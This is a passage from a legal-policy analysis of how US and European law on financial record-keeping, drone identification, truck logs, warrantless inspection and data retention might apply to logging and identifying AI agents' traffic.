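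Enforcement greatly reduced that freedom. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage admitted that employees, including managers, had for years discussed business on personal phones by WhatsApp, text message and private email. The firm had kept hardly any of these messages. It paid $125 million to the SEC, and JPMorgan companies paid $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. In September 2022 the two agencies announced penalties totaling about $1.8 billion against large financial firms. By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties, and the CFTC had imposed more than $1 billion.

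The cases affected which channels firms used because a firm can preserve only the messages it can capture, and a message between two private phones never reaches its archive. To comply, a firm has to install software that copies business messages from those phones, or ban business on them and give staff an application that it can record. Many did both. The settlements typically required outside consultants to review the firms' policies and technology, and some banks cut the pay of employees who broke the ban.

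A logging duty for agents could develop in the same way. If the penalty for gaps in the log were high enough, the architecture firm would block every route that bypassed its gateway, even if the statute didn't mention a gateway. A regulator with inspection powers like the SEC's could also ask to see the archive. Section 17(b) of the Exchange Act lets the SEC conduct reasonable examinations of brokers' records at any time, without a warrant.

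Critics argued that the agencies were punishing firms for missing records without showing that anyone had been harmed, and that no firm could police every private phone. In September 2024, SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda urged the SEC to reconsider its approach. The SEC announced one more group of settlements in January 2025, with 12 firms paying about $63 million. Uyeda became acting chairman that month, and the mass settlements ended. In April 2025, FINRA asked its members whether its own rules on records and digital communications needed updating. These steps eased the pressure on firms but did not repeal the duty to preserve messages. A channel that exists only because of enforcement can thus weaken when an agency's leadership changes, so a legislature that wants a particular channel has a reason to write it into the statute.

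### Compelled records and the Constitution

*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is the leading decision on whether the government may force a business to keep records about its customers. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 authorised the Treasury to make banks identify their account holders and keep copies of cheques and other documents. The Act also required reports to the government, including on domestic cash transactions, though Treasury regulations limited these to transactions above $10,000. A bank, a bankers' association, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued.

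The Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping duty by six to three. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that a bank that keeps a copy of a cheque has not carried out a search or seizure for the government, because the government still needs legal process to obtain the copy. He also rejected the argument that the Act unfairly turned banks into government agents, because banks were parties to the transactions they recorded and had a stake in them, and the cost was not unreasonable.

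Justice Marshall answered in dissent that the seizure happens when the bank copies the document on the government's orders, so later legal process comes too late. His argument is stronger for AI agents than it was for cheques, because a bank would have kept many of its records anyway, whereas an operator might otherwise never have recorded what its agent read before making a purchase.

The Court considered the duty to report separately. It found the reports of domestic cash transactions reasonable with respect to the banks' own rights, since the government may require businesses to supply relevant information. It did not decide whether the reports violated the depositors' rights, because none of the depositors had shown that they made transactions large enough to be reported. Justices Powell and Blackmun cast two of the six majority votes. Powell, joined by Blackmun, warned that a significant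 extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs.

*Shultz* therefore gives good support to a law that makes an operator log its own agent's dealings and lets the authorities see the log only through legal process. The operator is a party to those dealings, as a bank is to its customers' transactions. The support is weaker for a law that makes a gateway company record traffic from its customers' agents, since the company may have no stake in what those agents do. Sending a government agency a live copy of all agent traffic would go far beyond the cash reports, which covered large transactions and contained a few facts about each. The Supreme Court has also become warier of large collections of company records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it generally required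 a warrant for a phone company's historical records of a customer's location, although the customer had shared that information with the company.

### A database of every order

Unlike the controls required by the Market Access Rule, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is not in the path of an order and cannot stop one. Brokers and exchanges send it a record of each step in an order, and regulators use the records to reconstruct what happened. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty*, which is critical of the CAT, describes it as tracking every quote, order and trade. By 2024 the CAT took in several hundred billion records on a typical trading day.

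The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2010, soon after the "Flash Crash" of 6 May, when US share prices fell by more than 5% in minutes and then recovered. Each exchange had its own records, and regulators had no quick way to follow trading across all of them. Rule 613, which the SEC adopted in 2012, required the exchanges and FINRA to build the CAT jointly. The SEC based the rule largely on section 11A of the Exchange Act, which lets it order these bodies to act jointly in running a national market system. The CAT began operating in 2020.

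The SEC badly underestimated the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Brasher (2025) compared the SEC's 2016 estimates with the actual costs. The SEC had expected the system to cost at most $65 million to build and $55 million a year to run. By the end of 2022, the exchanges and FINRA had spent $518 million on it and it was still incomplete. By 2023, it cost nearly $200 million a year. Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* puts the annual cost at over $248 million by 2025 and attributes the increase to growth in trading volumes and message traffic. A central record of agent traffic would carry the same financial risk, because that traffic is also growing and nobody can forecast its volume well.

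The lawsuit that Brasher decided was about who should pay for the CAT. In 2023 the SEC had approved a formula that charged a third of the cost to the buyer's broker, a third to the seller's broker and a third to the exchange or FINRA. But the exchanges and FINRA could pass their share on, so brokers and their customers might end up paying for everything. On 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the formula aside. It held that the SEC had not explained why brokers could now bear the whole cost when its earlier orders had required sharing. It also held that the SEC was wrong to rely on its 2016 economic analysis when it knew the real costs. The challengers also argued that the CAT itself was unlawful, but the court did not decide that question or whether they had raised it in time.

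Opponents of the database, including the New Civil Liberties Alliance in *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025), argue that Congress never authorised it. Section 11A mentions joint action by the exchanges but contains no instruction to record every investor's trades in one place. The privacy objection is that the government gathers data on millions of people it does not suspect of anything. *Shultz* addresses only part of this objection, because the CAT gives regulators direct access to the data and has no minimum like the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions.

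The SEC has responded by removing identities from the system. In 2020 it let brokers stop reporting social security numbers. The SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) ended the reporting of individuals' names, addresses and years of birth, on the ground that thieves who broke into the system could use them to impersonate customers. The CAT still gives each customer a consistent anonymous number, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers, then use their ordinary investigative powers to ask a broker for the name. Identity binding for agents, as Chan and colleagues propose it, would work similarly. The SEC's acting chairman said the names had not been necessary for the CAT's purpose, which suggests the original design collected more than it needed.

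The dispute over funding continued into 2026. The SEC issued a new order, and the same challengers returned to the Eleventh Circuit. SIFMA, the main trade association for brokers and investment banks, objects in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) that the order still puts two-thirds of the cost, and potentially all of it, on brokers. FINRA (2026) defended the database as essential to market oversight but called for lessons to be drawn from its governance and funding.

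On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the consolidated audit trail (CAT). According to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC would repeal Rule 613, and a new Rule 17a-26 would require exchanges and brokers to report substantially the same data to the SEC or a company it appoints. Only authorised regulatory staff could use the data, and only for regulatory purposes. Congress would fund the system, but the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which would probably pass them on. Earlier cuts had reduced annual costs by more than $100 million. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that such changes were unlikely before late 2027.

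The takeover would make one agency accountable for the cost and security of the data. It would also remove the industry-run company that now holds the data, which might strengthen the privacy objection.

### What the rules require when the trader is an AI agent

US financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software, but withdrew it in June 2025. In June 2024, FINRA's Regulatory Notice 24-09 reminded members that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The CFTC's staff gave the firms it regulates a similar reminder in December 2024.

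If a broker's AI agent sends an order to an exchange, the order must pass the checks required by the Market Access Rule and is recorded in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). If the agent writes to a customer about an investment, the broker must preserve the message. The broker must also supervise the agent's work and cannot escape liability by blaming the model's developer.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended, and that their many steps can be hard to audit. It suggests that firms consider tracking an agent's actions and decisions, restricting what it can do, monitoring its access to systems and deciding where a person must review its work. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs. The report creates no new legal duties, so a broker does not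 have to send an agent's internal tool calls through a recorded gateway unless an existing rule covers them.

The Market Access Rule also covers orders from an investor's own agent, even though the investor has no licence. These orders go through a broker, which must apply the checks whether a person or a program wrote the order, so the broker does not need to know that an agent is involved. A checkpoint for all orders avoids the problem of detecting agents, which every proposal for an agent-only channel has.

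### How far the analogy reaches

The Market Access Rule works because Congress had already made orders pass through registered brokers. Operating as a broker without registering is generally illegal, and an exchange may admit only registered brokers. The SEC could therefore require brokers to check the orders they handled, and it could suspend or expel a broker that didn't comply. An architecture firm, by contrast, needs no licence to run an AI agent. If a regulator ordered one gateway to inspect the agent's traffic, the firm could send the traffic another way.

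Securities orders are also unusually easy to check. An order specifies a security, a price and a quantity in a standard format, and the checkpoint can compare the price with the current market. An agent's request to delete a file or send an email has no market price. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the operator wanted, and the gateway may not have that information. Some limits would also work for agent traffic, such as caps on spending, requests per minute and repeated actions, but automatic checks would be much less reliable at deciding whether an unusual action was harmful.

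The constitutional position also differs. Brokers choose to enter a business with a long history of inspection, and courts allow some warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries. An architecture firm that uses an AI agent has not chosen to enter such an industry.

The analogy is strongest where agents must deal with a company that already holds a licence. Congress could require banks and card issuers to check payments that agents make, which would put the purchase of the $400 monitor through a compulsory checkpoint. That would miss an agent that broke into a computer without buying anything. To cover all agent traffic, Congress would have to create a new checkpoint, either by licensing operators or by forbidding websites and tool providers to accept agents that had not come through an approved gateway.

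## Remote identification for drones and electronic logs for trucks

Since September 2023, most drones in the United States have had to broadcast an identity while they fly, and since December 2017, most trucks that cross state lines have had to carry a device that records their drivers' hours. The equipment monitors the drone or truck but cannot stop it. A drone pilot and a group of truckers challenged the rules as unconstitutional searches and lost. The two rulings are a good starting point for working out how the Fourth Amendment would apply to AI agents.

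### What a drone broadcasts, and who can name its owner

In 2016 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to develop standards for identifying drone operators and owners remotely, and in 2018 it extended the same requirements to most hobby drones. In response, the FAA issued *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), usually known as the Remote ID rule, which applies to every drone that its owner must register. According to an FAA summary (2021), a drone of 0.55 pounds or less is exempt unless someone flies it under rules that require registration, such as those for commercial work.

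The D.C. Circuit's *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), the ruling that upheld the rule, lists what a newly built drone must send:

- its serial number;
- its position, altitude and velocity;
- the position and altitude of the control station, which usually means where the pilot is standing;
- the time;
- an emergency status, such as a low battery, if there is one.

The drone must send this message at least once a second from take-off until it shuts down. The pilot may not switch the broadcast off, and must land as soon as practicable if it fails. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. The rule exempts flights indoors or inside a netted enclosure, and lets drones without Remote ID fly within the pilot's sight in FAA-approved areas.

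The signal is local radio, probably Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby can read it with a phone app. Brennan, who brought the case, put the range at about a mile. The message contains no name. Identifying the owner requires matching the serial number with the FAA's registration records, and the D.C. Circuit read the rule as allowing only the FAA to do that. The agency can give the owner's details to outside police when those details are necessary and relevant to its own enforcement work.

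The FAA compares Remote ID to a car's number plate. For agents, the closest match is the identity binding that Chan and colleagues propose.

### Why the FAA dropped the internet requirement

The FAA's 2019 proposal was much closer to a monitored channel. Drones would have sent their data over the internet to private service suppliers, which would have stored it for the FAA to consult later. *FAA Announces Final Rule for Remote Drone ID* (2021), by the privacy organisation EPIC, notes that the proposal would have let some drones skip the live broadcast and only submit data to one of these suppliers. EPIC had asked for a broadcast that the public could read.

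In early 2020 the FAA convened an industry group to advise it on the network, but the final rule dropped the idea. AAAE's *FAA Releases Long-Awaited UAS Remote ID Final Rule* reports that the FAA cited technical and regulatory challenges. Many members of AAAE, which represents airport executives, had also feared that the cost of an internet connection would deter owners from complying and would outweigh any benefit to safety. Drones often fly where mobile coverage is poor, and a hobbyist might have had to pay for a data plan to fly a cheap aircraft.

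The FAA gave up the ability to look up past flights when it chose local broadcast. An official has to be within radio range during the flight or have a receiver there. The agency said it had no plans to collect or keep the broadcasts. It had dropped the network mainly for practical reasons, but the decision later helped it in court.

### The challenge by RaceDayQuads

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot, and his drone shop, RaceDayQuads, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the whole rule. Brennan accepted that Remote ID was appropriate when tied to real safety and security concerns, but objected that this version let the government track every pilot at all times without a warrant. Because he challenged the rule as a whole, he had to show that it would be invalid in every application, a hard test to meet.

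Judge Pillard's opinion began by reasoning that pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a drone's location during flight, because people fly drones in the open air where others can see them. She recognised that the government can still violate the Fourth Amendment by watching public conduct too closely, but found that the rule did not authorise this. The rule required owners to install a transmitter, and a transmitter does not intrude on anyone until somebody exploits it. The broadcasts were also brief and local. An FAA survey had found that recreational pilots averaged seven flights and about 94 minutes in the air per month, whereas people carry their phones all day. The FAA also kept the owners' names separate from the messages.

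As part of this reasoning, the court pointed out that the final rule did not authorise anyone to store flight data for police to search later, and that the FAA had dropped the proposed network, which would have allowed this. A rule with the 2019 database would have been much harder to distinguish from the phone-tracking cases that Brennan relied on.

The D.C. Circuit said that government collection of drone data might one day violate a pilot's privacy, and that a pilot could still challenge a particular use, such as one that revealed activity at home. It did not decide whether police could use the data in ordinary criminal investigations. The government would have to amend its privacy notice for the registration records and invite public comment before police could match broadcasts with owners for purposes beyond aviation safety and security. The court also did not rule on the FAA's fallback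 argument that even if Remote ID involved a search, no warrant was needed.

### Remote ID in practice

There is little evidence on how well the rule works. The FAA does not appear to publish the share of drones that broadcast correctly or the number of penalties for those that don't. Owners had registered 865,505 drones by mid-2022, but that is only a rough indication of how many drones the rule might cover. The FAA postponed enforcement from September 2023 to March 2024 because broadcast modules were scarce and it had approved few of the special flying areas.

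In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that many of the police agencies it had interviewed knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was planning a system to give police quicker access to registration details but had no timetable for it. Keeping names out of the broadcasts helped the rule survive in court, but it also made the rule less useful to a police officer who sees a drone over a stadium. It is too early to say whether the rule deters reckless flying, and a pilot who intends harm can fly a drone that doesn't broadcast.

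### Electronic logs in trucks

Federal law has limited truck drivers' hours since 1935, because tired drivers cause crashes. Drivers traditionally used paper logs to prove compliance, but the logs were easy to falsify. In 2010 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration ordered carriers with poor compliance records to install electronic recorders. The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals struck down that rule because the agency had not considered how to stop carriers from using the recorders to harass drivers. Congress settled the question of authority in 2012 by telling the agency to require electronic logging devices in most interstate commercial vehicles.

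The agency's 2015 rule affected an estimated 3.5 million drivers. According to the Seventh Circuit's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), the electronic logging device connects to the engine and records the date, time, location, engine hours, mileage, and the identities of the driver, vehicle and carrier. It records these when the engine starts, when the driver's duty status changes and once an hour during driving. It records the location only to within about a mile.

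The driver and carrier store these records, and the government does not hold a copy. Officials may read them without a warrant at the roadside or during an audit, but only to enforce the limits on hours. The device keeps the original entry even if someone edits it, which protects drivers from carriers that press them to change their logs.

The truckers argued, among other things, that the devices recorded too little, because the statute called for devices that work "automatically" and they read this to exclude any manual input by the driver. The Seventh Circuit replied that a device needing no manual input would require constant video or sensors on the driver's body, and that Congress would not have ordered such surveillance through one ambiguous word. A court would probably give a similar answer to an agency that tried to turn a general duty to keep records of AI agents into a duty to send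 the agency all their content.

The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the mandate was a search under the Fourth Amendment. It said that even if it was, officials could inspect the logs without a warrant because trucking was so heavily regulated. The court also reasoned that any search takes place when an official reads the data, rather than when the device records it. On that view, roadside checks of electronic logs differ little from the checks of paper logs that drivers had accepted for generations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which made the ruling final (Holland & Knight, 2017).

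### When a demand for data is a search

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. Under the usual test, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on something a person tries to keep private and society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. A search for evidence of a crime generally requires a warrant based on probable cause. If there is no search, the government needs no justification under the Amendment.

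The third-party doctrine makes it easier for the government to show that no search occurred. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by his bank, because he had voluntarily shown them to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone customer dialled. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave the architecture firm with little protection, since its agent continually sends instructions and files to a model provider.

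*Carpenter*, the 2018 decision on phone-location records, limited the doctrine. The Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's records. The records revealed far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and people could hardly avoid creating them because modern life requires a phone. They also covered everyone, so police could choose a suspect and then look up that person's past movements.

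The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google search its stored location records for phones near the bank. Google supplied data on 19 unnamed users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data did not count as a search. The justices disagreed by six votes to three. They also rejected the argument that the suspect had given up his privacy by switching on Google's location service. They did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

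The most important part of *Chatrie* for agents may be the Supreme Court's comparison of the location records to emails, documents and photographs that a user regards as his own even though Google stores them. The instructions and drawings that the firm's model provider holds for it fit that description well, so the firm would have a strong argument that the government conducts a search when it takes them.

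The argument is weaker for traffic data. A list of the services an agent contacted looks more like the dialled numbers in *Smith*, which the Court has not overruled. *Chatrie* also concerned an individual's movements, and the Court stressed that people can hardly do without phones. A court might say that a company, by contrast, chose to use an agent. Some courts still apply the third-party doctrine to revealing digital records. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), which the lawyer Fallon contrasts with *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

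*Chatrie* also weakens the drone ruling. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on the shortness of drone flights, but the Supreme Court has now said that a search still counts as one however little it finds. Remote ID would probably still survive, because drones fly in public view and the FAA keeps no database of their flights. An agent's visit to a website is not in public view, so a duty to identify agents would need a different defence.

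### Inspections without a warrant

Even when an inspection is a search, the government may not need a warrant if the business belongs to a closely regulated industry. The leading case is *New York v. Burger* (1987), about a car junkyard in Brooklyn. A state law let police inspect the records and vehicles of such yards, partly to find stolen cars, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business must meet three conditions:

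1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspection without a warrant is necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The rules do the job of a warrant by telling the owner that the inspection is lawful, defining its scope and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

Electronic truck logs met all three requirements because road safety was a substantial interest, paper logs had proved unreliable, and the rule limited inspectors to a narrow set of data and a single purpose.

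Showing that an industry is closely regulated is the harder step. The Supreme Court has recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. The Seventh Circuit held that trucking is also closely regulated, as at least six other appeals courts had, after considering how long and how thoroughly the government had regulated it and how dangerous it was. The history of regulation had to relate to the inspection in question, and inspectors had been checking drivers' hours for decades.

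Running an AI agent has no such history, and no comprehensive set of rules covers the architecture firm's use of one. The lack of history might not be decisive. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Supreme Court observed that if a long history were the only test, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. Congress could use that remark to defend detailed safety rules and inspections for companies that develop the most dangerous AI systems, but it would help much less in justifying them for a firm whose agent buys office equipment.

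Businesses outside these industries are protected by the Supreme Court's (2015) ruling in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. A city ordinance required hotels to record details of their guests and keep them for 90 days. Police could demand the records at any time, and refusing was a crime. The Court struck down the inspection provision by five votes to four because hotels could not have a neutral person review a demand before facing a penalty. It declined to treat hotels as closely regulated because most of the rules that applied to them also applied to many other businesses, and counting those rules would turn a narrow exception into the general rule. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that hotels were closely regulated.

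Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains that an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge, meets the review requirement if the hotel can contest it before complying. No review is needed if the hotel complies voluntarily. Police who reasonably suspect tampering can seize the records while the dispute is pending.

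*Patel* left the duty to keep the guest records in place. The city attorney therefore said that most of the law had survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). But the city lost the possibility of a check at any moment, which Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) says was itself meant to deter crime.

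### Bulk demands on online platforms

*Patel* concerned individual officers inspecting one hotel's records at a time, whereas New York City's 2018 law on short-term rentals required Airbnb and its competitors to hand over data on their hosts every month. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of New York* (2019), Judge Engelmayer of the Southern District of New York found that the law probably violated the Fourth Amendment and blocked it with a preliminary injunction before it took effect.

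Data Protection Report's *Companies Right to Privacy* (2019) stresses that the ruling rested on the companies' own right to privacy, not their users', and that the companies' claim under the Stored Communications Act did not justify an injunction. An operator or model provider can therefore object to a bulk demand for agent data without having to prove that its customers' privacy rights survived the third-party doctrine. The judge, quoted by Courthouse News, said that platforms keep such data private because rivals could exploit it and because customers are more likely to stay with a platform that protects it. Both reasons apply to a model provider's records of its customers' agents.

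The judge objected mainly that the law was not tailored. SDNY Blog's *Judge Engelmayer Enjoins on Fourth Amendment Grounds City Law Requiring Homesharing Platforms* quotes him comparing it to an identical subpoena sent to every booking service, every month, with no end date. Had the law applied in 2016, it would have given the city a near-copy of Airbnb's data on more than 700,000 bookings. The law also gave companies no neutral forum to contest the demand before each monthly deadline, as *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (Van Voris, 2019) reported.

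The decision was a preliminary one from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. The parties settled in 2020 after the city agreed to narrower reports. New York later required hosts to register and, from September 2023, barred platforms from processing bookings for unregistered hosts. The city controlled illegal rentals better by requiring hosts to identify themselves and platforms to check registration than it had by trying to collect everything.

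### Three duties for an agent operator

Suppose Congress required the architecture firm's agent to send an ID with every request. If only the shop received the ID, and a registry released the firm's name only through legal process, this would probably not be a search. The government would receive nothing until it asked, as with a drone's broadcast. (Compelled identification also raises First Amendment objections, which are separate.)

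The design of the ID would matter more for agents than for drones, because a drone's signal fades within about a mile, while an agent's ID would stay in the logs of every service it visited, perhaps for years. If the agent used one permanent ID everywhere, anyone who collected those logs could reconstruct much of the firm's work, and a government that did so would have the kind of record that troubled the Court in *Carpenter*. Giving the agent a different ID for each service would avoid most of this problem, and the registry could still link those IDs to the firm when a court ordered it to.

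A duty to keep logs for inspection also has good legal support, provided that it is separate from the government's power to read them. *Shultz*, the 1974 decision on bank records, upheld a duty to keep records that the government could obtain only through legal process. The Seventh Circuit likewise treated reading the records as the search. When an agency asks to see a firm's log, *Patel* requires that the firm be able to contest the demand before it faces a penalty. Congress could easily write that protection into a statute, and most firms would probably comply with the demand without contesting it.

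The agency could no longer make surprise inspections, so a dishonest operator would have time to alter its log. A partial remedy, drawn from the truck rule, is software that preserves the original entry whenever someone changes it. Congress should also keep the contents of the logs as narrow as those of truck logs. A log of times, tools and amounts spent would be much easier to defend than one containing every client's drawings, even if the operator stored both on its own disk.

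A general duty to stream all content live to a government agency would very likely be unconstitutional. It would take private documents from every operator, indefinitely and without suspicion. Airbnb at least had a month between demands, but an operator would have no chance to object before each message left its computer, so the review that *Patel* requires could not take place. The third-party doctrine would do little to help the government, because the operator would be sending its own papers directly to the agency. The exception for closely regulated industries would not cover ordinary operators either.

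The government's best argument would be that it had a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement. The Supreme Court has allowed some searches without individual suspicion on this basis, including drug tests of railway workers after accidents in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). The FAA raised a similar argument in the drone case. An agency could say that it wanted to stop runaway agents quickly, not to prosecute anyone. But the railway tests applied to workers in dangerous jobs after specified events, while the stream would cover everyone all the time. The argument would also be weaker if the agency shared the material with police, since the Court held in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) that ordinary crime control could not justify stopping drivers at drug checkpoints without suspicion.

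The government would have a better chance if the stream were limited to traffic data, because it could then rely on *Smith*. Operators would reply that a continuous record of every service and tool their agents used reveals far more than a list of telephone numbers, and after *Chatrie* they would have a fair chance of winning.

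## European court rulings on blanket retention of traffic data

In 2006 the European Union (EU) ordered telephone and internet companies to keep traffic data about almost everyone who used their services. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, annulled the order in 2014. The court has since ruled in detail on which data a state may make companies keep, about whom and for what purpose.

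The CJEU treats keeping a record as itself an interference with privacy, so a duty to log agent traffic needs a justification even if nobody ever opens the log. In *Shultz* and the truck case, by contrast, American judges reasoned that any search happens when an official obtains or reads the record.

### The 2006 directive and why the CJEU annulled it

The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive after the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. It required providers to keep data showing the source, destination, date, time, duration and type of each communication, as well as the equipment used and the location of mobile phones, but not the content. Agence Europe reports that each state chose a retention period between six months and two years.

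The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and applicants in Austria challenged the directive. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU tested it against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that traffic data could help. It also accepted that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact, because providers did not keep the content of communications.

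The CJEU struck down the Data Retention Directive because it went further than was strictly necessary. Traffic data, taken together, can reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships. The CJEU's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014) calls the directive's interference with fundamental rights "wide-ranging and particularly serious". The directive covered people with no connection to serious crime, even an indirect one, and made no exception for lawyers or others bound by professional secrecy. It set no objective limits on which officials could see the data, did not require a court to approve access, and let providers store the data outside the EU.

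### How the CJEU built a scale

The annulment did not automatically remove national retention laws. Tele2, a Swedish carrier, told its regulator that it would stop keeping the data, and British politicians challenged a new UK retention law. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the CJEU held that such laws must comply with the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of communications and allows exceptions only for listed purposes. The ruling barred states from ordering general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime but allowed targeted retention to fight serious crime.

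In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the CJEU rejected several governments' argument that national security lay outside EU law, holding that EU law applies whenever a state imposes duties on providers. However, it allowed a state facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" to order providers to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited, renewable period. On the same day, in *Privacy International*, the CJEU held that even national security does not justify making providers send everyone's traffic data to the intelligence agencies.

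Germany's narrower law required providers to keep most traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, and excluded email. In *SpaceNet* (2022) the CJEU still found the retention general and indiscriminate, because a few weeks of data can reveal a great deal about someone. It also refused to treat serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security.

The second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling (2024) concerned Hadopi, a French agency that pursued people who shared copyrighted files. Rights holders gave it the IP (internet protocol) addresses from which people had shared the files, and internet providers matched the addresses to names. The CJEU allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight any crime, if the law ensured "watertight separation" from other data so that nobody could combine the two into a picture of a person's life. Hadopi could usually obtain a name without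 prior review, but an independent body had to approve before it later linked a repeat offender's name to the files, if the link could reveal private details.

The rulings leave the following scale. A source IP address is the address from which a connection starts.

| Purpose | Data that a state may make providers keep | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| Any crime | Customers' civil identity, such as names | Everyone |
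| Any crime | Source IP addresses, in watertight separation from other data | Everyone |
| Serious crime | Source IP addresses, for a limited period | Everyone |
| Serious crime or a serious threat to public security | Other traffic and location data | Targeted people, places or similar groups |
| Serious threat to national security | All traffic and location data, for a limited period | Everyone |

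Targeted retention can be based on evidence about particular people, or on places such as airports and areas with a lot of serious crime. The criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, and must connect the data to the aim of retaining it. Some states have applied these criteria very broadly. *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026) argues that Belgium's geographical criteria cover almost the whole country. Berthélémy and Lund write for the digital-rights groups EDRi and IT-Pol, which oppose blanket retention.

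The national security exception has also stretched. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) cites the scholar Landerer's finding that French authorities have affirmed a threat to national security continuously since 1994. France's highest administrative and criminal courts accepted general retention on this basis. A state that used the same exception to require retention of agent logs could presumably renew the requirement for decades, although the CJEU seems to have meant the exception for emergencies.

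The rulings also limit access to retained data. A court or independent body must normally approve a request for traffic or location data in advance, except in urgent cases. The CJEU held in *Prokuratuur* (2021) that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to give this approval. Officials may use the data only for the purpose that justified keeping them or for a more important one. Police investigating an ordinary hacking case therefore could not use agent logs that a state had ordered to be kept only because of a threat to national security.

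### The Strasbourg court on interception and encryption

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the CJEU, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention also binds countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom. The Strasbourg court has been more willing than the CJEU to let states collect communications in bulk, provided the safeguards are good.

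*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) arose from Edward Snowden's disclosures about British taps on international internet cables. The Strasbourg court said bulk interception becomes more intrusive at each stage. Computers first collect and discard traffic, then search the rest with "selectors" such as email addresses. Analysts read some of the results, and agencies may keep or share them. The court held that a state may use this method against serious threats from abroad if safeguards cover every stage. It also doubted that collecting traffic data is always less intrusive than collecting content.

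The British system failed on three counts. A minister, rather than a body independent of the government, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors tied to a named person without prior internal approval. A law on agent checkpoints would need at least an independent body to approve the categories of traffic that officials search for, and a stricter process before they target a single operator.

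*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) set a firmer limit. Russian law required messaging services to store the content of all users' messages for up to six months and traffic data for a year, and to give the security services the means to decrypt messages. In 2017 the security services demanded that Telegram provide the means to decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. These users had chosen end-to-end encryption, so even Telegram could not read their messages. Telegram refused because it would have had to weaken the encryption for all users.

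The Strasbourg court found that the Russian law violated the right to privacy. It objected to the storage of everyone's messages, to the security services' direct access without adequate safeguards, and to a decryption duty that would affect people who were not suspected of anything. It held that general access to content on these terms impaired the very essence of the right. The CJEU had used similar words about general access to content in *Schrems* (2015). Such a finding matters because under the Charter no public interest can justify a law that destroys the essence of a right.

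*Podchasov* would not stop a court from ordering the architecture firm's model provider to hand over the firm's messages, because the provider can already read them and the order would not weaken anyone else's encryption. A law that banned end-to-end encryption between agents, or made every operator's traffic readable at one state gateway, would be much more like the Russian law in that case.

### The governments' case for retention

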